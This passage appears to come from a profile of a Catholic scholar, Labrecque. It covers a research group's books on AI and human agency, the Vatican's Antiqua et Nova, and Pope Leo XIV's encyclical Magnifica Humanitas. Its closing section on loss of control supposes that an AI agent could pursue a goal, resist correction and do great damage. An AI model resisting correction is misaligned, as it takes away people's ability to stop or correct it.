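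The group has published two books. The first, *Encountering Artificial Intelligence*, came out online in December 2023 and in print in 2024. Its lead authors were Matthew Gaudet, Noreen Herzfeld, Paul Scherz and Jordan Wales, and Labrecque was one of sixteen contributing authors. *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* starts from Francis's idea of a culture of encounter and examines how AI affects people's relationships with one another and with God. It argues that AI researchers tend to define intelligence as manipulating symbols and solving problems, while the older philosophical and theological tradition sees it chiefly as the experience of understanding reality. The book treats consciousness as necessary both for intelligence in this older sense and for real relationships, and so holds that a person cannot have a real relationship with a chatbot, even one that seems personal. The second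 half applies Catholic social teaching to AI in everyday life.

The second book, *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), had Scherz and Brian Patrick Green as lead authors and Labrecque as one of eleven contributing authors. It is about responsible agency, by which the group means action that a person freely chooses, informed by reason and aimed at human goods. In computer science, an agent is something that acts, and a rational agent is one that acts to get the best expected outcome. The group accepts these as technical definitions but argues that AI, as it exists and is likely to develop, lacks responsible agency because it cannot reflect on what is good and freely pursue it.

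The group is mainly concerned that AI weakens this agency in people. Software can manipulate their choices, take over decisions about their lives, and leave them without skills they once had. A traveller who relies on a translation app may lose the language, and then get stuck with an airline's chatbot when only a person could solve the problem. The group argues that to be free, people need friends, supportive institutions and a worthwhile purpose, as well as freedom from interference. Its proposed remedies include regulation and better design.

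The second book holds that people who are asleep, in a coma or seriously ill keep the potential for agency, and that failing to exercise it does not diminish their dignity. This is very close to Labrecque's position on dementia. He may have contributed the point, but the book credits its text to the group and the idea is common in Catholic thought. The books are good evidence of whom he works with and which arguments he is willing to put his name to, but weaker evidence of his own views on any particular point.

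Neither book is official Church teaching. In his foreword to the first, Paul Tighe of the dicastery compared it to a working document for further discussion.

### *Antiqua et Nova* and *Magnifica Humanitas*

The Vatican has since issued two documents on AI that carry more authority. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) is a note on artificial and human intelligence by the Vatican's doctrinal office and the Dicastery for Culture and Education. It opens with the belief that intelligence is part of how God made human beings in his image, and with the command to till and keep the earth. Labrecque had used the same verse in 2020 and 2022 to explain what technology is for. But the note is mainly about how human intelligence differs from a machine's, which is closer to the research group's first book than to his article on ecology. In its second book, the group quotes the note on conscience, which the group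 says only human beings have.

Pope Leo XIV signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 15 May 2026 and released it ten days later, according to the Diocese of Montreal's *Pope Leo XIV Issues First Encyclical on Artificial Intelligence and Human Dignity*. Two of its themes match the concerns of Labrecque's 2024 abstract. Boston College's *Magnifica Humanitas* reports that Leo warns against replacing human relationships with artificial ones. According to a commentary in U.S. Catholic, another of his central arguments is that AI's apparent weightlessness is a dangerous fantasy, because it hides the physical toll of producing AI and makes people forget the limits they must live by. This is close to Labrecque's point about data centres.

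Leo's language is stronger than Labrecque's. When he presented the encyclical, Leo said that artificial intelligence "needs to be disarmed" and that he had chosen the word deliberately (Link, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV's encyclical warns of AI risks*). He illustrates the danger with the Tower of Babel, whose builders used a shared technology to secure power. Labrecque asks for stewardship, restraint and rest, and uses the Sabbath as his image of the remedy.

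These similarities do not show that Labrecque influenced either document. He and the Vatican draw on the same sources, above all Genesis and the social teaching of earlier popes. His three articles predate both documents, so they cannot be responses to them. His colleague Green has a clearer link to the encyclical, having discussed it and the technocratic paradigm in *Technocracy and Encounter*, a Comment podcast episode.

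### Loss of control over advanced AI

Some people who work on AI fear that advanced systems will act against human wishes and that nobody will be able to stop or correct them. Labrecque does not discuss this fear in the 2020 essay or the 2022 article. He reports that Smith and Kelly raised AI weapons, cyberattacks and mass surveillance at the Rome ceremony, but these dangers come mostly from people using AI as they intend. The 1986 instruction he quotes refers to human beings enslaved by their own domination, but there too the threat comes from people with technical power and their wish to master everything. It is unclear whether Labrecque thinks loss of control is unlikely or simply outside his subject.

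The research group's case against AI agency does not settle whether people can control AI. A system that is an agent in the computer scientists' sense can pursue a goal, resist correction and do great damage without a conscience or free will. Noovo Info's *Les agents d'IA sont «des outils, pas des personnes»* (2026) reported that Leo told a group of AI experts on 30 October 2026 that machines are "tools, not persons", but this does not settle the question either, because whether AI is a person is separate from whether people can control it. On his flight home from France on 28 September 2026, Leo said that the more extreme prospect of AI destroying humanity does not keep him up at night, according to The Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV says he's not losing sleep over AI apocalypse fears*.
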